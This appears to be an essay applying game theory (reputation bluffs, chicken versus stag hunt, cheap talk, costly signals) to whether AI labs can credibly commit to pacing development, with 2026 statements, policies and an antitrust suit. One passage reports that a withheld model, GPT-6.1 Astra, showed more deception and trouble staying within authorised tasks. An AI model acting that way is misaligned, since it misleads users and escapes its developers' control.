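The player whose reputation would take longer to reach certainty therefore has to yield at once with some probability, so that its reputation jumps and catches up if it doesn't yield. Suppose the demands are equal, but one player has a reputation of 5 percent and the other has a reputation of 1 percent. The weaker player yields at once with a probability of 80 percent, because that is the probability at which not yielding raises its reputation from 1 percent to 5 percent.

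Demanding more also weakens a player. If both players start with a reputation of one percent and one raises its demand from 60 to 80 percent, its concession rate falls to half the other's. It would need a starting reputation of 10 percent to keep up, so it yields at once 90 percent of the time. Pei and Vairo describe this as a trade-off between asking for more and building a reputation faster.

In Abreu and Gul's model, players settle almost immediately when obstinate types are very rare and there are many demands to choose from. Pei and Vairo find that costly delays return when a buyer doesn't know the seller's production cost, provided the possible costs are far enough apart and a low cost is likely enough. Labs are also unlikely to know how much other labs would lose from a pause.

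Two labs could face this problem while bargaining over the terms of a joint pause. Suppose they keep racing until one accepts the other's terms, with a disaster hazard of 1 a year until then. Waiting is now much worse for both labs, so when each demands 60 percent, each concedes at a rate of 2.2 a year instead of 0.2. There is still about a 19 percent chance of a disaster before they agree. Each lab expects to get no more than the 40 percent share it could have had by accepting the other's terms immediately, so equal bluffs leave both worse off than an equal split.

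### A suspicion that produces cooperation

Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in 1982 that a small suspicion can also make players cooperate. They studied a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. If both players are known to be ordinary, they race in every round, by the same backward reasoning as in the chain-store game. But there is a small chance that one of them follows tit for tat, pausing in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move.

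In the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier table, joint restraint brings 8, racing alone 10, a mutual race 4 and pausing alone 0. A lab could plan to pause for as long as its rival does, but race in the last round regardless. Compared with always racing, this plan gains 4 in total for each round after the first against tit for tat, and loses 4 once against a rival that always races. Even if every ordinary rival always raced, a one percent chance that the rival plays tit for tat would make this plan better than constant racing in a game of more than 100 rounds.

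An ordinary rival also has a reason to imitate tit for tat, since revealing that it is ordinary would end the cooperation. The number of rounds in which anyone races therefore has a limit, which depends on how strong the suspicion is but not on how long the game lasts. In a long enough game, the players cooperate most of the time.

So a one percent suspicion that a player follows a fixed rule can deter a competitor, prolong a standoff or sustain cooperation, depending on the rule. If rivals suspect that a lab will match whatever they do, the lab can draw them into restraint even if its own payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. It would lose this advantage if it convinced them that it would race regardless.

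### When the bluff works

The four games from the beginning show when a reputation for racing is worth having. The table gives a lab's payoff when its rival is certain, and correct, about what the lab will do and responds as well as it can.

| Game | Lab known to race | Lab known to pause |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4 | 10 |
| Chicken | 10 | 4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 0 |
| Deadlock | 8 | 0 |

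In the prisoner's dilemma and in Deadlock, the rival races either way, so being taken for a racer gains the lab nothing. Bluffing that it will never stop helps the lab in chicken, where the rival's best reply to a racer is to pause, but backfires in the stag hunt, where the best reply is to race. With these payoffs, the rival pauses in chicken and races in the stag hunt once it thinks the lab is more than one-third likely to race.

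The same contrast appears when each side is unsure of the other's payoffs. In *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, Baliga and Sjöström give each player a private level of hostility, h. A player that races alone gets h, and one that races against a racer gets h − c. Holding back brings 0 if the rival does the same and −d if the rival races. When c is larger than d, the game is chicken for players with middling hostility, and a player races if

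h > (c − d) × the chance that the rival races.

Players back down if they have only a little to gain from racing, because their rival may be a type that always races. This encourages the more hostile players to race, which makes still more of the others back down. Fear spreads here too, but it makes the more hostile players more aggressive and the others less.

The effect can be strong. Suppose c − d is 1 and each player's hostility is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.1 and 1.1. Each player then races half the time. If one player's range shifts up by 0.1 and both players know it, that player races 77 percent of the time and the rival only 27 percent. If the rival didn't react, the more hostile player would race 58 percent of the time.

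In a matching stag hunt, d exceeds c by 1 and hostility ranges from −1.1 to 0.1. Both players again race half the time at first. The same increase in one player's hostility makes that player race 77 percent of the time and its rival 73 percent. The chance that both race rises from 25 to 56 percent, whereas in chicken it falls to 21 percent.

In both games, a player is worse off when its rival races, whatever the player itself does. Looking hostile therefore helps in chicken and hurts in the stag hunt. A rival that believed a false impression of hostility would respond just as it would to a true one.

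A slight difference in reputation can matter even more between similar labs. Baliga and Sjöström study a game of chicken between players whose hostility levels are almost the same, apart from a difference known to both. If this difference is large compared with the remaining private uncertainty, there is only one equilibrium, in which the player known to be more hostile races whenever it has anything to gain and the other races only if racing is its dominant strategy. When both the difference and the uncertainty are small, there are several equilibria, and either player may be the one to yield.

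### Is the AI race a game of chicken?

Fudenberg and Koh do not analyse this bluff, but their formulas suggest that it would fail in both of their models. In the main example of *Racing to Ruin*, a lab that is certain it faces a racer keeps racing. A bluffer that also kept racing would get 1.18, compared with 10 if both labs had stopped at once. If the bluffer stopped first, it would get only 3.24 with a two-year detection lag.

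In the newer model, where labs can restart, only a leader slows down for a racer, and only when the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff. Above that cutoff, it would also slow down for a cautious laggard, so a laggard gains nothing by pretending to be a racer. Between the two cutoffs, a leader waits only for a laggard that it expects to start pacing, so a laggard that bluffs may lose the leader's cooperation. It would help a lab in this range to be known as one that races only if its rival does. The same threat keeps both labs pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

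Both models assume that only the most advanced lab creates danger. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture in *Racing to Ruin* that if a second lab near the frontier adds to the danger, a lab that stops might encourage the others to race for longer, because its exit makes racing safer for them. A cautious lab could then benefit from pretending to be an unconditional racer.

Extra danger from a second lab is not enough by itself to make bluffing worthwhile, however. In the earlier example, victory is worth 1, defeat −1 and catastrophe −9. Let a joint pause be worth 0. If each AI independently has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a lab should pause when its rival races. But racing alone is worth 0.8 − 1.8, or −1, so a bluffer that scared its rival into pausing would be worse off than if both had paused. Whenever the two risks are equal and independent, any danger large enough to make the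 rival pause also makes racing alone worse than a joint pause.

The game becomes chicken if competition makes each AI much more dangerous, for instance because both labs take fewer precautions. Suppose the risk is 5 percent for a lab racing alone and 20 percent for each of two labs racing together. The payoffs are then 0.5 for racing alone, 0 for a joint pause, −1.4 for pausing alone and −3.24 for a mutual race. A rival pauses if it thinks the chance of facing a racer is above about 21 percent. The bluffer gains 0.5 if the rival pauses and loses 3.24 if it doesn't, so it should prefer a joint pause unless it is at least 87 percent sure that the rival will pause. A lab gains most from the bluff if it would be careful when alone at the frontier.

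*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) examines what makes a contest a game of chicken. In its model, two states decide whether to make an irrevocable claim to disputed territory. Conflict follows if both make claims, or if only one does and the other refuses to concede. The game is chicken when conflict is very damaging, because a state that holds back and then concedes is sure to avoid it. If conflict is less damaging and moving first is a large advantage, the game can be a stag hunt.

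The authors add that the link between high costs and chicken depends on this guaranteed way out. If states feared surprise attacks that led straight to conflict, high costs and a large first-mover advantage could produce a stag hunt instead. AI labs are closer to this case, because a lab that pauses can still suffer a catastrophe caused by its rival. A bluffer would have to believe that a second racer makes the danger much worse, and that its rival believes this too.

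### Holding out to stop second

A cautious lab might attempt a milder bluff. It doesn't pretend that it will never stop, only that it won't stop first. In *Racing to Ruin*, the lab that stops second keeps advancing until it hears that its rival has stopped, and it keeps that lead for good. When news travels fast, Fudenberg and Koh put the advantage of stopping second over stopping first at about

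(α + β)/(rω)

for each unit of current profit. During an average lag of 1/ω, the second lab's progress raises its own profits at rate α, while in the opposite position its profits would shrink at rate β. Dividing by the discount rate r turns the difference into a permanent gain.

With the paper's example numbers, stopping second is worth about 7.5/ω more than stopping first, where ω is the yearly rate at which news arrives. If news takes a month on average, ω is 12 and the advantage is roughly 0.6. But each year of joint racing lowers each lab's payoff by about 7.5, so a standoff of about a month would cancel the advantage. The approximation is poor when news is slow. With a two-year lag, the exact advantage is 2.2, which makes holding out much more tempting.

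A lab that holds out for its rival to stop first needs the rival to think it is stubborn but would respond to a stop. With a two-year lag, stopping first is worth 3.22 to a rival that sees a one percent chance of facing a racer. At 80 percent it is worth 1.24, and above about 83 percent the rival would rather race forever. A lab that seems too likely to be a racer therefore gives its rival no reason to stop. If the rival expects cautious labs to give in eventually, each month that passes without a stop also makes the lab look more like a racer.

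### What the bluff can cost

A lab usually has to do more than talk to pass for a racer. It may sign contracts for computing power, promise investors a new model every few months, or keep training when it would rather stop. If the hazard rate is 1 per year, one month of extra training carries an 8 percent chance of disaster.

These commitments may also be hard to undo. Baliga and Sjöström describe how China and India moved forces into disputed mountain regions in the late 1950s, partly because of political pressures at home. Neither wanted a war, but neither could back down, and they fought one in 1962. Two labs that tried the same bluff at the same time could likewise each commit before seeing the other's commitment.

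A lab that seems impossible to stop also gives governments a reason to step in. Fudenberg and Koh report that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement in 2026 urging the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace AI development. They also cite proposals to sustain US-China cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. A state taken for an unconditional racer would be an obvious target for such a threat.

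Rewarding rivals for standing up to a bluffer may not help unless the reward is large. Li and Pei find that in the entry game, a small subsidy for entrants leads an established firm that wants to build a reputation to fight more aggressively, while a large subsidy removes its reason to fight.

The most direct harm is that the rival races in response, as it would in a stag hunt and as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn. Outsiders can do similar harm. In earlier work summarised in Baliga and Sjöström's 2019 paper, hawkish third parties could start conflicts in games like the stag hunt by sending messages that spread fear. They could not do so in games like chicken, where pacifists could prevent a conflict by persuading one side to back down. A politician who insists that the country will never slow down could therefore hurt the country's position in a stag hunt, even if its labs are cautious.

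### Has anyone tried it?

One example of the bluff comes from the Cold War. During the Berlin crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told an American visitor that Berlin was not worth a war to the United States. When the visitor asked whether it was worth one to the Soviet Union, Khrushchev replied, "No, but you are the ones that have to cross a frontier." The Soviet Union was already in place, so the Americans would have to take the step that risked war.

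Recent statements about AI are harder to read this way. When Scott Bessent said the United States can't pause, he demanded nothing of China and gave it no reason to yield. He presented American racing as a response to Chinese racing. Donald Trump made the same kind of argument when he said restrictions would help China. Either man may have hoped to discourage Beijing, but both were also answering critics at home who wanted a slowdown, which is enough to explain what they said. Alibaba may have announced its roadmap to superintelligence to warn competitors, but it could just as well have been addressing investors and customers.

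The heads of the leading American labs have mostly tried not to be taken for racers. After Dario Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced their support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. This would make sense if they expected rivals to answer racing with more racing, or if they only wanted to reassure the public and the government. A lab that intended to race would also have good reason to voice support.

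## Can a rival's words and record be believed?

An unconditional racer gains most when its rivals pause, so it has good reason to claim, as a cautious lab does sincerely, that it would pause too. Baliga and Sjöström cite a version of this problem from the game theorist Robert Aumann. In a stag hunt, each player wants the other to hold back regardless of its own plans, so the other seems to learn nothing about those plans from a promise of restraint. Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless prove that cheap talk, meaning statements that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs, can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero.

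### How free talk can stop an arms race

The proof builds on Baliga and Sjöström's arms-race model, in which each player has a private cost of arming, and fear of the few types that would arm whatever the other player does can lead everybody to arm. They add a stage in which both players simultaneously announce "Hawk" or "Dove" before each decides whether to arm.

In the simplest arrangement, players with low costs of arming say Hawk and everybody else says Dove, but this makes an arms race certain. A player who says Hawk reveals that it is inclined to arm, so its rival arms in self-defence. Players with low costs would therefore rather say Dove if that could prevent a race, so the arrangement holds only if a race follows either message.

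The arrangement that works has three groups:

| Group | Cost of arming | Message | What the player does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Lowest, including all dominant types | Dove | Arms |
| Fairly tough | Slightly higher | Hawk | Holds back if the rival also said Hawk, otherwise arms |
| Normal | Highest | Dove | Holds back if the rival also said Dove, otherwise arms |

A very tough player intends to arm anyway, so it says Dove to keep its rival unarmed. Most rivals are normal and stay unarmed only if they hear Dove. A normal player also says Dove, because saying Hawk would start a race with nearly any rival.

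A fairly tough player cares most about doing the same as its rival. If it says Hawk, it knows that both sides will hold back if the rival also says Hawk, and that both will arm if the rival says Dove. If it said Dove, it would have to either hold back and risk being the only one unarmed, or arm and pay for weapons every time.

In the earlier example with costs spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, about 1 percent of types were dominant and everyone armed. With talk, about 20 percent of types are very tough, 4 percent fairly tough and 76 percent normal under Baliga and Sjöström's equations. A player with a cost of 0.2 is fairly tough. It loses 0.1915 on average by saying Hawk, 0.1924 by saying Dove and arming, and 0.2069 by saying Dove and holding back. It therefore says Hawk, though its average loss is only about half a percent lower than if it said Dove and armed.

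The results improve as the gain from arming alone shrinks and dominant types become rarer:

| Share of dominant types | Neither arms | Only one arms | Both arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 58% | 30% | 12% |
| 0.11% | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| 0.011% | 93% | 6% | 1% |

Without talk, both players arm in every row. Baliga and Sjöström prove that, with talk, the chance of arming can be brought as close to zero as desired if dominant types, who arm whatever the other player does, are rare enough.

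In the second column of results, a very tough player has deceived a normal one. No form of cheap talk can prevent this, because a very tough player would never alert its rival by revealing itself. Normal players accept this risk as long as very tough players are rare, and every type does better on average than it would without talk.

Normal players and racers both say Dove, but the racers are lying. The players who say Hawk are the fairly tough ones, who would hold back if they were sure that their rival would. Because no racer says Hawk, hearing Dove slightly raises the probability that a rival is a racer, from 1.11 to 1.16 percent in the first row. Talk helps by taking the fairly tough players out of the group that says Dove, which leaves a gap that stops fear from spreading from the racers to the normal players.

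### What can break the arrangement

This works only if both players expect the messages to carry this meaning. If the players ignore the messages, a race is again certain. A second, worse equilibrium has the same three groups, and in it nearly half of all types say Hawk when dominant types are very rare. The two players' messages then match only about half the time, so they still race the other half.

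Talk also fails if a side gains a lot by arming while the other does not, because the game is then a prisoner's dilemma and both sides arm whatever they have heard. And talk cannot help if the danger comes from false alarms, because the players are then reacting to faulty warnings rather than to doubts about each other's preferences.

Baliga and Sjöström find examples of all three groups in history. Britain was a sincere dove when it offered Germany a "naval holiday" for 1913, but Germany responded hawkishly. Hitler was an insincere dove in 1935, when Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35 percent of Britain's. The British knew they could not easily judge German strength but thought the risk worth taking, as a normal player would. Ronald Reagan was a hawk who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later successfully concluded arms-control talks with it. These leaders are easier to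 classify now than they were at the time.

### An experiment with free talk

Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested a simplified version of this game with 160 people at the University of Birmingham. Each person played once against an anonymous partner. A computer assigned each player a cost of arming, which was 3 with 10 percent probability, 5.1 with 40 percent probability, and higher otherwise. If only one player armed, that player gained 5 minus this cost, and the unarmed player lost 11. Players with a cost of 3 were therefore dominant types.

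The higher cost was 9 in two of the four treatments and 8 in the other two. Khan chose these numbers so that fear should spread to everyone only when the cost was 8. The instructions called the two choices X and Y and didn't mention weapons. In half of the treatments, partners could first write each other whatever they liked.

| Highest cost | Players who armed without messages | Players who armed with messages |
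|---|---|---|
| 9 | 22 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| 8 | 26 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

The difference between 22 and 26 is small enough to be chance, but the messages cut the share of players who armed from 60 to 7.5 percent, which is too large a drop to be chance. Players who expected their partner to arm were much more likely to arm, so the messages may have worked by changing those expectations.

This is strong evidence that talk can help, but it doesn't confirm the mechanism in the theorem. With Khan's payoffs, a player with a cost of 5.1 would lose 3.06 on average by saying Hawk and only 2.6 by saying Dove and arming, so the three groups could not form. The payoffs may also explain why lowering the cost from 9 to 8 made so little difference. A player with a cost of 8 who expects everyone with a lower cost to arm does equally well by arming or holding back.

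The players may have trusted each other because few people want to deceive a partner for so little money. A player with a cost of 3 gained only one pound by arming against a partner who held back. AI companies have far more to gain. Khan also cites an experiment by Clark and colleagues in which agreements were fragile when players wanted their partner to make a particular choice whatever they chose themselves. A lab is in that position if it wants its rival to pause whether or not it pauses itself.

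### The promises of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, the heads of four leading AI developers endorsed slower progress within nine hours of each other. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay in the morning, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with it by lunchtime, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed in the evening (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

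Only the first of the three steps in Amodei's plan was unconditional. In that step, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. In the second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which Amodei said would require government support. In the third, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought a ban on uses such as making biological weapons was the most feasible of these agreements. He thought it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for self-improving AI.

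Amodei also said the democracies should slow down by no more than the lead that American companies have over China. If they slowed more than that, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. He called for pacing and said this did not mean halting training.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman promised evaluators the same access. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. ABC News reports that he welcomed a federal framework but saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he accepted that the shift to safety would have a cost.

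Musk and Hassabis promised less. In the posts that Berkowitz quotes, Musk wrote, "Dario is right," and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Neither post committed a company to anything, and Berkowitz noted that it was still unclear whether the four agreed on what "slow" meant.

These statements could still be informative even though they all pointed the same way. In the first row of the cheap-talk example, nearly 96 percent of players say Dove, so four independent players would all say it about 84 percent of the time. But the messages in that example are informative because a few players are willing to say Hawk. If every lab has to endorse safety to satisfy the public, the fairly tough labs also say Dove, and the messages no longer distinguish them from the others.

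### Self-interest or strategy?

The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is sincere but comes second to commercial ambition. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race at the time, and that Anthropic would revise them if they got in its way. Karpf's main evidence is that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing.

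David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, their statements were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. An article from The Conversation, republished by EconoTimes as *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, lists other possible motives. A slowdown could delay stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones. A safety pause could also be an excuse if progress stalled.

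That last explanation looks weak, since AI has continued to advance quickly. It also conflicts with Amodei's own account that progress had become drastically faster since the summer, which he gave as one of the main reasons to slow it.

The others are plausible, but they don't all undermine the promises in the same way. A cautious lab prefers a joint slowdown because it expects to be better off under one, so evidence that a slowdown would benefit Anthropic is also a reason to expect Anthropic to keep to it. Benefits that come from the announcement alone are more suspicious. If a lab can delay a law or improve its reputation by endorsing restraint, it gains whether or not it slows down, so a racer would make the same announcement.

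Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, puts less weight on motives. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, he says the companies see a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't exploit it. Even if they sincerely want to slow down, investors press them not to, and AI stocks fell after the announcements.

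In November, Amodei (2026) replied in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Amodei also defended the company's wish to stay ahead, arguing that a successful company can pull others towards safer practices because they compete with it for staff and customers. This gives a safety-minded lab a reason to lead, but a racer could make the same argument, since it wants to stay ahead anyway.

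Altman answered the charge of waiting for favourable rules by promising not to wait. Constantin reports in another article, *Sam Altman* (2026), that Altman said OpenAI would slow down without Congress, but added that pacing is not stopping. The promise met Sacks's challenge in words, and outsiders could then compare it with what OpenAI did.

### How much should a record change a lab's mind?

Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is a racer, so the odds are 9 to 1 that the rival is cautious. When the rival does something, under Bayes' rule the lab should multiply these odds by the probability that a cautious lab would do it, divided by the probability that a racer would.

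If 95 percent of cautious labs and 90 percent of racers would endorse a slowdown, an endorsement changes the odds that a rival is cautious to 9 × 95/90, or 9.5 to 1. The chance that the rival is a racer falls only from 10 to 9.5 percent. Suppose the rival then has an opportunity to slow its training for three months, and that 40 percent of cautious labs and 5 percent of apparent racers would take it. If the rival slows down, the odds rise to 76 to 1 and the chance that it is a racer falls to 1.3 percent. If it doesn't, the odds fall to 6 to 1 and the chance rises to about 14 percent.

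The percentages are invented, but the calculation shows why behaviour that cautious and racing labs share can't be used to tell them apart. A cautious lab races when it expects others to race, so years of rapid development don't reveal which type it is. In 2023, an open letter asked every lab to pause its largest training runs for six months, and none did. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no lab could be confident that the others would follow. Racers would have ignored the letter anyway, so the failure to pause doesn't show which labs are cautious.

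The most useful evidence would be how a lab behaved when it knew its rivals had slowed and it could have taken advantage. The leading labs have never all slowed together, so nobody has seen how each would behave in that situation.

### Promises with conditions

Several of the labs' promises depend on what others do. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so, as Felstead reports. OpenAI had earlier promised in its Charter, which Felstead (2025) quotes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival met that description, and a lab that wanted to continue could find fault with the rival's values or safety.

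Other clauses instead let a company relax its safeguards if its rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

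A cautious lab might well write such a clause, but a racer could also use it as an excuse. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival makes the excuse less useful. It also prevents two labs with the same rule from repeatedly lowering their standards in response to each other, so another lab would have to lower its standards first each time.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

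This is how a cautious lab reasons when it expects its rivals to race, and it fits the models in which a lab gains nothing by slowing down while a rival races. But the promise to pause lasted only until keeping it looked like a disadvantage. Rivals that had relied on the 2023 policy now know that Anthropic may rewrite a commitment before it applies.

Anthropic's public position on pausing has also shifted. After the conditional offer in June, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in a November essay, while saying that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In December, Amodei supported a global pause that included China. These positions are partly compatible, because including China would meet one of the November objections, that authoritarian states would build AI first. But Amodei had also objected that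 pausing would delay AI's benefits, and a global pause would delay them too. A rival therefore has reason to be unsure what Anthropic would do if everyone else stopped.

### Promises and conduct

Companies have kept some voluntary promises much better than others. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments they made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was a little over half. The average for protecting the files that contain a trained model was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

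The scores depend on what companies disclosed, so a secretive company could have scored badly while keeping its word. Some secrecy about security is also sensible. But a rival usually has the same public information as the researchers, so it would find it equally hard to tell whether the company had kept its promise. None of the commitments required a company to slow down, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of whether it would.

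Anthropic has begun to carry out at least one promise it made in September. According to Amodei, it was working with evaluators inside the company by November. This makes its other statements somewhat more believable, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has slowed, because a company can work with evaluators while it races.

OpenAI's conduct soon gave outsiders a more direct test. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that on September 28 the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

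Giving up a release is more informative than a supportive post, because it costs revenue and may let competitors gain customers. But a racer might also withhold a model that deceived its users or exceeded its instructions, since releasing it could damage the company's reputation and lead to lawsuits. If a racer were half as likely as a cautious lab to withhold such a model, withholding it would lower a 10 percent suspicion that a lab is a racer to about 5 percent. If both were equally likely to withhold it, the suspicion shouldn't change.

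The decision also concerned a release, not the speed of development. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company can hold back a flawed model and use the same researchers and computers to train the next one, as an unconditional racer would. The episode is therefore better evidence that OpenAI applies its release standards than that it would slow down if its rivals did.

### When talking is risky

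The theorem assumes that talking carries no penalty, but for American AI labs it can carry legal risk. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against their harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead warns that a joint pause could fall into this category, since the labs would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

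Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might refuse to count safety among them. Felstead points to a case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the law. A court might treat AI differently because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product. But a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out, and state prosecutors could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

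The legal danger depends on how the labs arrange the pause. Felstead compares three versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities leads its developer, and then other developers of similar models, to pause:

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Reassurance to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Weak, because nobody has promised anything |
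| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Intermediate, because one lab's failed test can still hold back another's product | Stronger, because the auditor sees all of them |
| The labs sign a pausing agreement | High | Strongest, if they can verify it |

The features that would make a pause dependable, such as firm commitments, notification and penalties for cheating, also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Conditional promises cause a similar problem before anyone signs anything. A cautious lab needs to tell its rivals "We will slow down if you do," but this can also sound like an invitation to restrict output together.

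On September 18, six days after the statements, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). According to Felstead, the plaintiffs would need to show an agreement, since each company may decide separately to slow down. Several executives endorsed one essay within hours, and they may have coordinated or may each have been responding to the same news.

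The suit could affect what labs say even if it fails. In the earlier paper, Felstead argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies from working together on safety. Lawyers may advise executives to keep their statements vague, and rivals would then learn even less about when a lab would slow down.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, though Constantin points out that in Europe they would have nobody to ask. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse" and propose other ways to structure safety talks. Altman's view that OpenAI could act without a waiver gives these critics some support, since a lab needs no permission to slow down alone. But a cautious lab that would slow down only if others did would still have an honest reason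 to want a waiver.

Felstead also opposes a general exemption, which could shelter ordinary collusion, and prefers a narrow mechanism with strict conditions. In November, most of the antitrust experts questioned for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would make conversations safer, although private plaintiffs could still sue.

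Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop when their models cross specified danger thresholds, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. In his November essay, Amodei calls for legislation that includes speed limits on self-improving AI. If the government could enforce such a law, a cautious lab would have less need to know whether its rivals were racers. The lab would also learn less about them, since a racer facing large enough penalties would slow down too.

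## Which actions can make restraint credible?

Until such a law exists, a cautious lab can convince its rivals that it is not a racer only by doing something a racer would not do. Economists call this a costly signal, an action that is worthwhile for one type of player but not for another. The idea goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, in which able workers prove their ability by earning degrees that less able workers would find too much trouble to earn.

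An action separates a cautious lab from a racer when the cautious lab would gain more from being believed cautious than it would lose by taking the action, and the racer would gain less than it would lose. The cautious lab in the first table gets 10 if both labs pause and 4 if both race. Its rival pauses if it believes the lab is cautious, so the lab gains 6 from being believed. If a racer gets 12 by racing alone and 5 when both race, it gains 7 from being believed, because a trusting rival pauses and leaves it to race alone.

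An action that lowers both labs' payoffs by the same amount can't show that a lab is cautious. Both labs would take the action if the loss were below 6, and neither would if it were above 7. Between 6 and 7, only the racer would take it, so a rival should treat it as evidence that the lab is a racer. An action that lowers the cautious lab's payoff by 1 and the racer's by 8 can show caution. The cautious lab takes it because it ends up with 9 instead of 4. The racer refuses because it would end up with 4 instead of 5.

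An expensive gesture is therefore less useful than a cheap step that hurts only those who later race. Inspection can be such a step. Suppose it costs any lab 1 to admit inspectors. If they catch a lab racing, its rival races too and the lab pays a fine D. A racer will race anyway, so it only has to decide whether the pretence is worth the trouble. If the inspectors catch it with probability π, it expects to gain 7(1 − π) and lose 1 + πD, so it stays away when

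π > 6/(7 + D).

Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse a cautious lab with probability f, it takes part only when f < 5/(6 + D).

| Fine | A racer stays away if the chance of catching it is above | A cautious lab takes part if the chance of a false accusation is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 83% |
| 5 | 50% | 45% |
| 17 | 25% | 22% |

Weaker inspection is enough if the fine is larger, but cautious labs then have more to fear from false accusations. If inspectors accused cautious labs as often as racers, no fine could separate the two.

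### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) compares two ways leaders can make a threat believable. They can sink costs by spending money they will not get back, for example by mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters would punish them for breaking. In his models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely.

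Sunk costs work in Fearon's setting because a state that is willing to fight cares more about the prize, and so will spend more to get it. In the example above, by contrast, the racer gains more from being believed than the cautious lab does, so the racer can outspend it. Cautious labs therefore have good reason to tie their hands instead. But a lab that has promised to pause whatever happens must keep pausing even if its rival turns out to be a racer, so the promise should bind it only while its rivals hold back too.

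*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies these ideas to AI and adds two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs continue into the future, as when a company accepts regular checks on how it uses its chips. Reducible costs come at the start, but the company can recover them later if it behaves as promised. Their example is investing in models whose workings people can understand.

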